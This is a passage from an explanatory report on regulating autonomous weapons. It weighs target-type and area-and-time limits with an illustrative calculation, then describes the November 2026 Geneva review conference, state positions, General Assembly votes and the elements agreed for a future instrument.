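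Limiting autonomous weapons to a list of targets such as tanks also rules out many lawful targets. Wood notes that both Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles for supplies and even for assaults. An army facing such vehicles will be under pressure to add them to the list.

Limiting the area and time in which a weapon operates can greatly reduce its chance of meeting civilians. Suppose, again with invented figures, that civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre of a front line independently, at an average rate of one every ten hours. A weapon active over one square kilometre for 15 minutes would meet an average of 0.1 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.025 vehicles, which is about a 2.5% chance of meeting any. One that searches 20 square kilometres for 12 hours would meet an average of 0.1 × 20 × 12 = 24. In a real war, the vehicles would not be independent. Shelling in one village can send a hundred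 families down the same road within an hour, much as one power cut led many of Waymo's cars to request help at once, and the commander's estimate would then fail when a mistake would kill the most people.

Wood and the ICRC agree on more than their conclusions suggest. He agrees that a weapon without limits on time and place could be gravely dangerous, and the ICRC would accept some autonomous weapons against military equipment. They disagree about weapons aimed at people, which the ICRC would ban outright and Wood would judge case by case.

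### What states decided in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that now has 128 members and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it restricts. Its members held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. According to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), they agreed that a group of government experts should write an international instrument on them by 2028, but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. The experts will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

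| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Brazil and five other states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Decision | An instrument whose legal status is still open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The conference worked by consensus, so a single state could block a decision. Opinion was clearer in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes by majority. In October, 163 states supported a call to negotiate, nine abstained and five opposed it: the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the Geneva outcome a "significant achievement" that kept a binding treaty possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, as Anews reports.

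The conference also endorsed a set of elements that the experts had adopted on 4 September for the future instrument. 日本時事新聞 reports that these include a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on target types, area and duration, and a way to stop the weapon where feasible. They also include safeguards against biased data and against people's tendency to trust machines too much, and the principle that responsibility can't pass to a machine. This is essentially the middle position, but each state decides which limits are suitable.

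An earlier draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report vol 14 no 1* reports that the group's chair moved this idea from the part about existing law to the part about duties specific to autonomous weapons. States still disagree about how much it requires. In a United Nations transcript, Türkiye says that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon. Russia holds that each state should choose its own form of control, according to the transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

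The text became weaker towards the end. On 3 September the chair explained that he thought it difficult to ensure that people understand a weapon, so the new wording of one paragraph required only that it can be understood (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The agreed elements include neither the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people nor a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, although 日本時事新聞 reports that the latter had wide support. The experts meet again on 1 March 2027.
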